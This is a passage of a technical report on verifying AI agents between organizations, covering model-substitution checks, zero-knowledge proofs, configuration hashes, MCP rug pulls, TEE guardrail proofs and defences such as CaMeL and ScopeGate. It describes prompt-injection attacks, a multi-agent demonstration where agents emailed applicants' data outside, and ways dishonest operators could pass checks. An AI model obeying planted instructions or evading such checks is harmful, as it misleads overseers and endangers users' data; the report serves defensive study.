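*f* ≤ 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*)

This gives 4.5% after 100 checks and 0.9% after 500. The formula assumes that the checks are a random sample of real requests, so it fails if the provider can recognize the checks. It is also of little use for a model like Kimi K2.5, because an honest provider would rarely pass 100 checks in a row.

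*DiFR* (2025) handles numerical variation better by comparing one token at a time. The provider and the verifier share the seed, the number that determines the random choices. For each token in the recorded answer, the verifier calculates a score for every candidate, including the shared randomness, and computes

*δ* = score of the verifier's choice − score of the provider's token

Rounding should change the chosen token only when two candidates are nearly tied, so *δ* stays small. A different model will more often choose tokens that the verifier scores much lower. The method detected major misconfigurations even when the verifier used a different type of GPU. The verifier still needs the weights, the complete input and the seed, which Song points out customers of proprietary services never have.

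### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights *W* much as a hash does. For an input *x*, a random seed *r* and an answer *y*, it then proves that

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*)

where *F* is the model's calculation and *W* are the committed weights. The verifier doesn't repeat the calculation. A simple example shows how this is possible. To check that two large matrices *A* and *B* multiply to *C*, someone can pick a random vector *v* and compare *A*(*Bv*) with *Cv*. This takes much less work than multiplying the matrices, and a wrong *C* almost always fails. Proof systems combine many random checks of this kind and arrange them so that the verifier doesn't need the weights.

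Until recently, these proofs covered only small models. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) proved the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model, in about 22 seconds. Two systems from November 2026 handle models of useful size. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves complete answers from models with about 30 billion parameters. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg compares with Sable, works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion parameters.

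| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds (Qwen2.5-32B) | About 111 tokens per second, in batches of 24 |
| Size of one proof | 134.8 MiB | About 18.8 MB |
| What it checks | Every token of the answer, including random choices | By default, one token after 1,024 tokens of text |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as Solberg's serving software needs to process the same tokens, and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Writing an answer one token at a time is much slower than processing finished text. At the software's 27.5 tokens per second for a single request, writing 4,096 tokens would take about 149 seconds, longer than the 92.5-second proof. Song reports that a FlashProve proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as an eight-GPU server needs to process the same text. Sable's proofs gradually reveal the weights,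 and about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model completely, so Solberg recommends Sable for auditors of open models.

Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because rounding would otherwise make the result ambiguous. The provider has to serve that version to its customers. In Solberg's test, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. For two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions scored within two percentage points of the originals on general-knowledge and mathematics tests.

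Song, an independent researcher, wants to let providers keep their normal software. FlashProve-Next records the computation as it happens and proves only randomly chosen pieces, with an allowance for rounding. If a share *σ* of the computation is wrong, *k* random samples catch it with probability

1 − (1 − *σ*)^*k*

By default, the system guarantees detection only when at least half of the computation or half of the tokens are wrong. A provider that replaced 49% of the tokens in every answer could pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% would require about 6.6 times the resources for each proof. A proof for a model with just 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds. The design hides the weights and any secret instructions, but Song has not yet proved that the version used for this measurement does so.

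### What could supplier B use?

Supplier B isn't the model provider's customer. It sees a few messages from an agent whose instructions it doesn't know.

| Method | What the checker needs | What supplier B has |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | Often hundreds of answers, and usually a reference copy | A few short orders |
| Fingerprint | Answers to chosen questions, and a library of models | An agent that should discuss only purchases |
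| Replay | The declared model, the full input and often the seed | Only the agent's messages |
| Proof | A commitment, the input and answer (or commitments to their secret parts), and a proof | All of these, if the hospital and its model provider supply them |

Supplier B can learn almost nothing about the model from an order with a product number, a quantity and an address. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that instructions and later editing can easily hide differences between related models, and the hospital's software may put every order into the same form. *AgentProv* found that text-based tests can also falsely flag an honest provider merely because it uses a different system prompt. It therefore compares which tools a model chooses in set situations, and it detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models it tested.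 But Supplier B can't set up those situations, and it sees only the tool calls that reach its own order system.

B could ask the agent to answer test questions before its first order. A well-built purchasing agent should refuse, since answering unrelated questions from strangers makes it easier to manipulate. If it did answer, the hospital could send the test questions to the model it named and use a cheaper one to place the orders. Ansari concludes that methods for checking deployed models are ready for use only if the deployer cooperates, and here the deployer is the hospital, the organization B wants to check.

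Replay would also require the hospital to reveal too much. The agent's input might include rival suppliers' quotes and the highest price the hospital would pay, which B must not see. An independent auditor could instead rerun a sample of past orders and give B a signed result. The auditor would need access to the same version of the model and would have to choose a sample the hospital couldn't prepare for. If the agent had relied on another agent's price comparison, Zhou's analysis shows that the auditor would have to check that agent too. Otherwise, the replay would confirm only that the purchasing agent's model had correctly processed prices that might be false.

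A proof suits B best because B doesn't need the weights or the ability to question the agent. B must still know that the commitment belongs to the model the hospital named. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the published weights if the model is open, but if it is proprietary, B has to trust the developer, as it does with the hashes used in hardware attestation. B also has to check that the order it received matches the answer in the proof, since the agent's software could have changed the order afterwards.

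One order may require many calls to the model. If the agent made 20 calls of 4,096 tokens each, Sable would need about 31 minutes and $1.30 to prove them all. That is a small cost for an order of 5,000 euros. But the proofs would fill about 2.6 GiB, take B's computer more than six minutes to check, and reveal information about the agent's inputs.

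## Can the agent's instructions and tools be checked?

Two purchasing agents can run the same model and behave very differently. One might have instructions to compare prices and a tool that reads suppliers' catalogues, while the other has instructions to favour one brand and a tool that can change delivery addresses. Supplier B couldn't tell from a proof of the model which of them sent the order, so it needs evidence about the configuration.

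### What a configuration hash shows

Instructions, tool definitions and safeguards are text or code, so the hospital can hash them as it would hash a file of weights:

*h* = H(instructions, tools, safeguards, settings)

The software first puts the configuration into a standard form, for example by sorting the tools by name, because the same list in a different order would give a different hash. The hospital's certificate authority then writes the hash, *h*, into the agent's certificate. Later, a checker hashes the running configuration and compares the result with *h*.

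If the two match, the configuration hasn't changed since someone approved it, but B still doesn't know whether it deserved approval. Suppose the hospital approved instructions telling the agent to split large orders so that each stays below 5,000 euros. The hash would still match every day. B can't read the instructions from the hash, so it relies on whoever approved them. A signature from an independent auditor who had read the instructions would be better evidence than the hospital's own approval.

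As with weights, a mismatch doesn't show how much has changed, but hashing each part separately at least shows B which part it was.

B also relies on whoever computes the current hash. A dishonest operator could run one set of instructions and hash another.

### Certificates tied to a tool list

In the March 2026 paper with the replay measurements, Zhou also designed a certificate that ties an agent to its tools, because agents can gain new tools while they run. Suppose the hospital certifies its agent for price comparison and ordering, and the agent then installs a web browser from a plugin marketplace. An ordinary certificate would remain valid, even though the agent can now do much more than the hospital approved.

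Zhou's certificate contains the model's name and version, limits on delegation and a hash of the whole tool list:

*h*(certificate) = H(name, version, code hash and permissions of every tool)

A service grants access only while the same calculation on the current tool list gives the same result. Adding the browser changes the result, so the agent loses access until a person or organization authorizes the new list.

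Zhou tested the system on five agents that worked together as a research assistant, with real calls to Claude models. It detected all seven attacks. Three involved an agent that used a tool missing from its list, an agent that ran an altered tool, and an agent that ran Claude Haiku 4.5 under a certificate for Claude Sonnet 4. The other four were a delegation without a valid certificate chain, a chain that was too long, an altered log, and output that didn't come from the declared model, which the system detected only through a replay. The system raised no false alarms in 90 runs without an attack, which included 630 tool calls. It added about 10 milliseconds to runs that took about a minute.

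Other tests in the paper support weaker conclusions. Nine attacks ran only as automated tests of the code. According to Zhou, these tests show that the algorithms work correctly but not that they would resist a real attacker. The system doesn't stop attacks that plant instructions in material the agents read, but it can help an investigator find the source afterwards.

For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only the public description, such as the name, version and input format, so the provider could change the code without changing the hash. If the tool list includes a tool that runs arbitrary code, the certificate shows that the agent has the tool but not what the agent will run with it. B also needs a trustworthy source for the current tool list, because the checking procedure takes that list as an input.

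Every approved change requires a new certificate. Zhou estimates about 520 certificate operations a year for an agent with ten tools and weekly updates, which software can handle easily. To reduce the number, Zhou suggests approving a range of versions, such as any release of version 2 of a search tool. But then a harmful update within that range wouldn't require a new approval.

### Tools that change after approval

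The purchasing agent may use tools that the hospital doesn't run, such as a price comparison service that it reaches through MCP. The service sends descriptions of its tools, and the agent's software passes them to the model, so changing a description can affect the agent the way changing its instructions would.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to Model Context Protocol (MCP) systems, describes an attack called a rug pull, in which a server behaves well until people trust it, then changes its tool descriptions, code or address. According to *MCP-38*, MCP clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. A client could prevent the simplest version of the attack by storing a hash of each definition at approval and asking the user to approve it again if the hash changes. MCP has no settled rule for such changes. Its Security Interest Group still lists among its topics whether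 a change after approval calls for a new version, a new approval or a security response.

Such changes are common. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in MCP's public registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web address, and 40.6% had changed their description or destination at least once while keeping the same identifiers. Some of this second group had only reworded their description. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

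Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found less change than Kraishan did. About 12% of entries changed within 30 days, and three quarters of those with enough observations never changed. Much of the difference comes from how the two studies count. Kraishan's 51.1% leaves out servers that have published only one version, and falls to about 21% when measured against the whole registry.

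The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so neither study could track how the tools changed. Kraishan recovered 69,027 definitions from servers' source code, but these showed the tools at only one point. Bharti recommends that people who audit registry descriptions recheck an entry when its hash changes and periodically sweep the whole catalogue. Rechecking only the entries that changed most often in the past would miss most new changes. The hospital has an easier task because it can compare the definitions of its own few tools every time the agent starts.

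Even an unchanged definition doesn't guarantee unchanged behaviour. The price comparison service could keep its description and start returning different results. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, propose testing for this directly. At approval, a checker sends the tool a set of test inputs and stores the answers. Later it secretly picks *m* of those inputs, sends them again and computes

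*D* = (1/*m*) × Σ *d*(new answer, stored answer)

Here *d* is 0 for identical answers and at most 1 for different ones. If *D* is too high, the checker rejects the tool.

The researchers repeated such tests eleven times over eleven weeks on 59 tools from 16 published servers. Seven tools gave different answers even though they had fixed version numbers. In a separate trial, the researchers gave an agent altered tools and counted the tasks in which false data reached it. The checks reduced that number from 15 of 16 to 9. The agent completed just as many tasks with or without the checks, so its success rate wouldn't have revealed the false data.

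Two altered tools always passed because no test input triggered the altered behavior. Chen and colleagues point out that the method also can't detect a tool that answers correctly while secretly copying data elsewhere. They add that the stored answers have to come from a trustworthy tool. A live price service would be especially hard to test because its correct answers change every day. The checker can ignore fields expected to vary, such as timestamps, but if it ignored prices, it would also miss false prices.

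### Memory that changes by design

An agent's memory changes as it works, so it has no fixed expected hash. After an order, the purchasing agent might note that the surgical ward prefers size M or that a supplier delivered late. If the certificate covered these notes, each new one would invalidate it. Zhou therefore leaves memories, preferences and conversations out of the hash.

However, the model receives both tool definitions and memories as text, and a false memory can influence it as much as a false instruction. Suppose a fraudulent email leads the agent to remember that the hospital's deliveries now go to a different address. Later orders could go there even though the model, instructions and tools still match their approved hashes.

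B could prevent that loss by accepting only tokens that limit delivery to the hospital's own address. This limit works whatever caused the agent's mistake. Zhou's system also logs hashes of what each agent receives and produces, which could help the hospital trace the source of the false note, but only after the gloves have gone missing.

### Instructions that the operator keeps secret

The hospital may not want to show B its configuration, because the instructions might contain the hospital's price limit and the tool list might name rival suppliers. With Zhou's basic certificate, a checker has to see the whole tool list to recompute the hash.

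The paper's enhanced version uses BBS+ signatures, which allow selective disclosure. The issuer signs the certificate's attributes together, and the agent can reveal some of them and prove statements about others. For example, it could prove that its model is on a list of acceptable models without naming the model. Producing such a proof takes about 14.7 milliseconds. Checking it takes 13.8 milliseconds, about 142 times as long as the basic check (0.097 milliseconds), but still much less time than a call to a language model.

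B learns only what the proof covers. If the proof shows only that the list contains the ordering tool, the list could also contain a tool that would worry B.

Another option is to keep the agent secret but prove that it ran inside a public safeguard. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), whose hardware signs evidence about the software it loaded.

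1. The operator puts an open-source safeguard inside a wrapper program and loads the wrapper into the TEE.
2. The TEE records the wrapper's measurement, *M*.
3. The wrapper then loads the secret agent, which *M* doesn't cover.
4. The wrapper runs the agent and applies the safeguard to its inputs, outputs and, where relevant, tool calls.
5. For each response, the TEE signs *M* together with H(input, response).
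6. The user computes the expected *M* from the public code and checks both values and the signature.

The operator can leave the input out of the hash, which would suit a hospital that doesn't want to reveal it. B could then confirm that an order passed through a particular safeguard without seeing the agent's instructions.

The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1 and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Verification detected every instance of tampering they tried: 10 of 10 changes to the safeguard's code, 100 of 100 to the signed report and 100 of 100 to the response. Any correct use of hashes and signatures would give these results, so the tests check the implementation more than the idea.

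With a TEE, safeguards and responses took 25% to 38% longer. Signing a report took about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took about 5. The server cost about 18 times as much, $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, mainly because the enclave has to hold the whole safeguard and its supporting software in memory. The higher price is still less than $5 a day.

Jin and colleagues warn against presenting the result as proof of safety. One safeguard they used, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content in their test, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. Because the safeguard is public, a dishonest operator can also look for ways around it. A flaw in the wrapper might let the agent's secret part bypass the safeguard altogether, so they recommend restricting that part to text that can't run as code.

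In the researchers' test system, the wrapper called Llama Guard through an outside service, so the TEE couldn't prove which model answered. The researchers leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

For the glove order, the safeguard could be a simple rule that blocks anything above 5,000 euros. Such a rule doesn't make mistakes, but B can check the amount without a TEE. B would gain more from proof of a safeguard against something it can't see, such as instructions planted in the web pages the agent reads. However, that kind of safeguard usually has to rely on an imperfect classifier.

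### An experiment with 14 attacks

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, November 2026) combined configuration checks with several other kinds of evidence and measured what each kind added. The paper describes a simulated group of eight organizations, each with five agents that do university office work, such as admissions and financial aid. The attack tests used two of the organizations.

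Four sets of checks can refuse a request:

- **Identity:** Did the sender sign the request with its private key?
- **Trust:** Is the certificate current, and does it come from an accepted authority that vouches only for its own organization?
- **Attestation:** Do the model, tools and instructions match the approved versions?
- **Policy:** Is this tool call allowed? The rules forbid changing another organization's records, processing a transaction twice and reading sensitive records in bulk.

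A fifth part keeps a signed log and can flag suspicious requests, but it doesn't block anything.

The researchers wrote five versions of each attack and tried each version three times on each of five models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They started without any checks and added one set at a time, with 75 planned trials per attack at each step. Five judge models then voted on whether each attack had been stopped.

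The table gives the percentage of trials in which the attack was contained. Nguyen and Husain inferred the values in italics from how the checks work, without running those trials.

| Attack | No checks | + Identity | + Trust | + Attestation | + Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a key requests a record | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Office agent gets orders to leak another office's data | 44 | 61 | 68 | 69 | 67 |
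| Employee requests a bulk export | 96 | 87 | 84 | 77 | 81 |
| Impersonator uses an unverifiable certificate | 53 | 56 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Someone resubmits an approval already used | 15 | 13 | 17 | 15 | 75 |
| Prompt injection | 51 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Swapped model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Altered tool | 79 | 77 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| One organization tells another to change its records | 15 | 19 | 13 | 16 | 71 |
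| Compromised partner supplies harmful content | 37 | 37 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Request combines private data from two offices | 31 | 21 | 23 | 29 | 32 |
| Expired certificate | 54 | *54* | 100 | *100* | *100* |
| Authority vouches for another organization | 75 | *75* | 100 | *100* | *100* |
| Altered system prompt | 27 | *27* | *27* | 100 | *100* |
| **All attacks** | 43 | 49 | 61 | 76 | 84 |

The configuration checks raised containment from 0% to 100% for a swapped model and from 27% to 100% for an altered system prompt. Without them, the substitute model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, went undetected because it did the work. The 27% came from models that refused to follow the altered instructions. The 100% results were almost certain in advance because ordinary code compared the running configuration with the approved one. The lower figures are more informative because they show how little protection the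 models gave by themselves.

Prompt injection stayed at about 52% throughout. None of the checks looks for instructions hidden in data, and an agent with an approved configuration can still follow them. The 52% is an average across models, two of which never resisted the attack and one of which resisted it 93% of the time.

The overall rise in containment from 43% to 84% depends on which attacks Nguyen and Husain chose. An expired certificate counts as much as prompt injection, although only the expired certificate is easy to detect. For the 11 attacks they tested at every step, containment rose from 40% to 80%. Some rows also changed by 10 to 25 points without any check that could explain it, and they treat changes of that size as noise unless a check explains them.

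The checks had little effect on task completion or speed in this setting. The agents completed 91% of normal tasks without the checks and 92% with them, and the checks took about 0.17 milliseconds per request.

### What the experiment leaves open

The tested models are small or old by current standards. Newer models might resist more of the attacks that rely on persuasion, which would raise the starting figure and shrink the apparent benefit of the checks. Using newer models would be less likely to change the result for a swapped model, because a substitute can work normally and give the receiving organization no reason to object.

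Four of the five judges were also among the tested models, so a model could grade its own replies. The judges agreed on 96% of their votes, so one biased judge would rarely change a result, but they could still make the same mistakes. In the first two columns, technical problems meant that three of the tested models sometimes returned empty replies for the first 11 attacks, and some of those may have been counted as successful defences.

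All eight organizations ran in one process on one computer, so the signatures never crossed a network and the attestation checks compared values within the same program. The experiment shows that the checks make the intended decisions, but not how well they would work between two companies with separate systems.

The main problem for supplier B is that the attestation covers the wrong agent. The testbed's software checks the first agent that a request reaches. If the hospital's agent contacted B's agent directly, the software would confirm that B's own agent had the right configuration, but B wants to know about the hospital's agent.

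Nguyen and Husain's software package does check the caller. The hospital's certificate authority writes the approved model, tool list and prompt hash into the agent's identity token. With each request, the agent sends a signed report of what it is running now, which B compares with the token. The researchers examined several open-source tools in October 2026 and found no other that let the receiving organization make this check. But the results in the table come from the testbed, so they don't measure how well the package works.

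The package also relies on the hospital's own computer to report what is running. It could expose an intruder who changed the agent's instructions but couldn't change the reporting software. But a dishonest hospital, or an intruder who controlled the whole computer, could run altered instructions and still report the approved hash. Nguyen and Husain suggest hardware attestation as a stronger source for these reports but haven't built it. Until someone does, B should treat a matching report as the hospital's own statement about its agent, which is worth very little unless B already trusts the hospital.

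## Why can a correctly authorized agent still be misused?

Suppose every check so far succeeds. The purchasing agent belongs to hospital A, runs the approved model with the approved instructions, and holds a valid token for gloves. Someone else may still decide what it does with that authority, a problem ordinary programs had decades before AI agents did.

### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article about an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there, including the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler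 as the place for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

The customer had no permission to change the billing file but could give its name to the compiler, which did. The compiler used its own permission on the file and had no way to detect that the purpose was wrong.

The obvious fixes don't work well. Making the compiler refuse every file in its own directory could block users who have legitimate access to a file there. If the compiler instead kept a list of forbidden names, someone would have to update it for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a command that let the compiler specify whose authority it was using each time it opened a file. This worked for two sources of authority, but Hardy reports that some programs soon needed more.

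### The double check

Supplier B could repeat Tymshare's mistake with a customer service agent that can open every customer's records. Suppose hospital A's agent asks for the delivery history of account 2093, which belongs to hospital C. B's agent looks up the account with its own access and sends back the history. Hospital A's token was valid, and B's agent had permission to read the database, but hospital A has now seen hospital C's delivery history.

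*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) expresses this as a condition. If *R* is the set of permitted pairs of user and resource, a confused deputy acts when

(agent, resource) ∈ *R* but (principal, resource) ∉ *R*

The remedy is a double check, which Reece's sixth requirement also demands:

allow = the agent may do this kind of action **and** the principal may touch this resource

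B's agent is allowed to read delivery histories, but hospital A is not allowed to see account 2093, so the database refuses the request. The database has to take the principal's identity from the verified token, because a sender can claim to be anyone in the text of a message. Ordinary code also has to make the check, since a message might cause a language model to skip it.

The double check would have protected Tymshare's billing records, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics, because customers had no access to the statistics file either. Work that a service does for itself therefore needs a separate rule. For example, if B's agent logs each request, B can hard-code the log's location so that no message can change it.

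Software for building agents often limits which tools an agent can use without checking whether the values in each call are authorized. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) found this to be the default in the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. A format check would reject "lots" as an amount but accept 50,000 euros, or a stranger's bank account, even if neither was authorized. Operators can add their own checks, and the audit didn't cover anything Stripe's servers may do internally.

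### A proxy that reuses someone's consent

An MCP server can act as a proxy that connects many agents to one outside service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how such a proxy can become a confused deputy. The proxy registers with the outside service once and uses the same identifier for every agent. When the purchasing manager approves access for the hospital's agent, the outside service stores a cookie in the manager's browser to record the approval. But because the agents share an identifier, the cookie doesn't record which agent the manager approved.

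An attacker can exploit this by registering a different agent with the proxy and tricking the manager into opening a link. The outside service finds the cookie and skips its consent screen. The proxy then supplies an approval that the manager gave for something else, and the attacker gains access in the manager's name.

To prevent this, the proxy must obtain separate consent for each agent before it contacts the outside service. The consent screen must show the agent's identity, the permissions it requests and the destination that will receive access. The proxy must also refuse any destination that doesn't exactly match the registered one. The attack relies on agents registering themselves, so it still works against proxies that support this deprecated method.

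Similar reasoning applies to shopping carts under the Model Context Protocol, where a server may give an agent a cart number to send back with each request. If the number alone opened the cart, anyone who guessed it could change the order. The server should therefore link the cart to the user identified in the verified token and refuse requests from anyone else.

### When the instruction comes from a stranger

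The double check works when the caller lacks permission for the target, but with prompt injection the caller may have every permission it needs. Suppose a stranger plants an instruction in an online catalogue to buy the most expensive gloves. Hospital A's purchasing agent reads it and orders them for 4,900 euros. The hospital is allowed to buy gloves, its agent is allowed to place orders, and the price is within the limit. Supplier B has no reason to refuse, since both the order and the agent are genuine.

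*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarizes the problem: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which an agent follows untrusted text using the authority of the person who assigned the task. They recommend recording both who passed authority to whom and where the text behind each action came from. A token can show B that the hospital delegated authority to the agent, but not that text in a catalogue prompted the order.

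Tymshare's compiler treated a file name only as a file name, but a language model receives both its task and the catalogue as text, and either can influence what it does next. According to Reid and colleagues, developers generally don't train models to question whether the author of an instruction had the authority to give it. This explains why, in Nguyen and Husain's experiment, containment of prompt injection was still about 52% with all the identity, configuration and policy checks combined.

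B's own agents are also at risk because they read messages from customers' agents. Hospital A's agent might copy a product description into its order without detecting an instruction planted in the description. B's agent might then follow that instruction, which would come from a customer B trusts.

### Documented cases

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) checked disclosed flaws in coding agents against the US National Vulnerability Database. Two of the flaws, in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, let an outsider's project act before the developer had agreed to trust it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated an attack that passed from one agent to another.

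| Case | Cause | Possible or observed effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, flaw listed in 2025 | The program could run a project's code before the user accepted the trust prompt | An outsider's project could run code on the developer's computer | Version 1.0.111 |
| Claude Code, flaw listed in 2026 | Loading a project could send data out before the user confirmed trust | An outsider's project could obtain data, including API keys | Version 2.0.65 |
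| Three cooperating agents, laboratory test, 2026 | One agent put text from a database into its instruction to another | The agents sent job applicants' details to an outside address | Separate channels for instructions and data |

The Claude Code vulnerabilities crossed an organizational boundary because developers often open projects that other people wrote. Rashidi doesn't report that anyone used them in an attack. They were in the program around the model, so making the model harder to persuade would not have fixed them.

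In the laboratory test, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinating agent got the data from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database, and it remained in the summary. The notification agent sent the summary to the colleague as requested, but also emailed it to the outside address. This was a demonstration, not an incident between companies, but hospital A's and supplier B's agents could pass on planted text in the same way.

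The hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 had a category for finding such flaws in coding agents, according to Rashidi. Contestants had to break in while the agent was in ordinary use, through something an outsider controls, such as a web page or a project. They demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three targets: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents, including Anthropic's browser agent, within ten days in July 2026. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to attack AI agents with indirect prompt injection.

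### How often does prompt injection succeed?

The answer depends on the model, the task and how many times the attacker can try.

| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, attacks that adapt to the model | 2.09% |
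| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coding, attacks that adapt to the model | 0.41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Several cooperating agents | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Several cooperating agents | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Several cooperating agents | 36.1% |

VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Opus 4.6. If each attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 86% of the time. The actual rate was below 86% even after 200 attempts, probably because nearly every attempt failed in some test situations while an early attempt succeeded in others.

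The adaptive coding results come from Anthropic's June 2026 system card, as reported by Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic also says Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The last three rows come from Peters-Gill and colleagues, who warn that GPT-5.5's zero may reflect the attacks in their test. They also cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every leading model. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, likewise reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon.

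Mellafe Zuvic found that when an attack presented a harmful, unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task, 12 low-cost models attempted it in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. Mistral Large attempted the action in 45.9% of trials with this framing, but in only 2.7% when the request was crude. These figures count attempts because the test environment blocked any real damage.

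Supplier B usually doesn't know which model sent an order, so it can't assume that the purchasing agent uses a resistant one. Even a low success rate matters if an attacker can easily plant the same text in thousands of catalogues.

### Limits that the model can't change

Since no model resists every attack, operators also limit what a misled model can do. One precaution is to keep credentials out of the model's reach, as Kasselman and colleagues require. Zhou and Zhang describe MiniScope, in which an intermediary makes requests for the agent without showing it any reusable credential. This protects the credential, but the intermediary will still send a harmful order if the agent's permission covers it.

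Narrow permissions reduce that risk. Mellafe Zuvic built ScopeGate, which checks each proposed action with ordinary code. For the glove order, its rule would be roughly

allow = tool is on the list **and** address and supplier are approved **and** 0 ≤ amount ≤ 5,000 **and** the request has a key that prevents repeats

The operator must write these limits without using any of the model's output, because the text that corrupts the order could otherwise corrupt the limits too.

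ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. It also blocked all 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that learned why its earlier calls had failed. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls. An earlier version accepted "not a number" as an amount, because checking whether that value is above the limit always returns false. The current version accepts only ordinary numbers within the allowed range.

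Fixed lists work less well when the right value isn't known in advance. If the manager asks the agent to pay the account named on a particular invoice, that account may not be on the list. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) addresses this by limiting where a value may come from. A language model writes the rules for the task from only the user's request and the tool descriptions. Ordinary code then checks each call against those rules, so it would accept the account number from the invoice but refuse a different one from an email. If the agent needs a permission that the rules omitted, a separate model reviews the request for it.

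In a test with Llama 3.3 70B, 5.1% of attacks succeeded against the full system, compared with 24% without these source checks on sensitive values. Removing the option to add missing permissions reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, which was lower than with no defence.

### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a 2025 design, prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. For the glove order, it would work as follows.

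1. A planning model reads the manager's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that gets the catalogue, finds the price of the gloves and orders them if they cost no more than 5,000 euros.
2. A second model reads the catalogue and extracts the price. It has no tools, so it can't order anything itself.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from and checks rules before each action. One rule might forbid a delivery address that came from the catalogue.

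In effect,

plan = *f*(manager's request, trusted descriptions)

The catalogue isn't an input to *f*. An instruction planted in it to email out the hospital's budget would fail because the program has no step for sending email. The catalogue can still affect which branch of the program runs, such as whether the agent orders now or waits for a lower price, but it can't add a branch. Security engineers call this property control-flow integrity.

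An attacker can also plant false data instead of instructions. If the catalogue gives a false price, the program may run as intended and still make a bad purchase. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), such attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with its normal rules. A strict mode reduced the rate to 0% by also tracking indirect influence, such as when an untrusted value decides which of two trusted values the program uses. But the paper notes that complete rules are much harder to write for real systems than for a test.

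### CaMeL between agents

All three agents in the job applicant demonstration used CaMeL, and each kept untrusted text away from its own planning model. The leak occurred because the coordinating agent put the summary into its instruction to the notification agent, which treated everything in that instruction as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering because text loses its "untrusted" label as it passes from one agent to another.

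The multi-CaMeL extension gives each message two parts. One contains the instruction, such as "send the attached text to the recipient". The other contains values that came from tools, which the receiving agent can use but its planning model can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output and keeps the labels on values as they pass between agents.

The researchers tested both designs on a benchmark with 949 attacks per model. Each cell below gives the percentages without CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent separately, and with multi-CaMeL.

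| Model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 91.1 / 84.4 / 84.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 86.6 / 73.2 / 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 / 0.5 / 0.0 | 78.4 / 38.1 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 / 0.4 / 0.0 | 76.3 / 42.3 / 26.8 |
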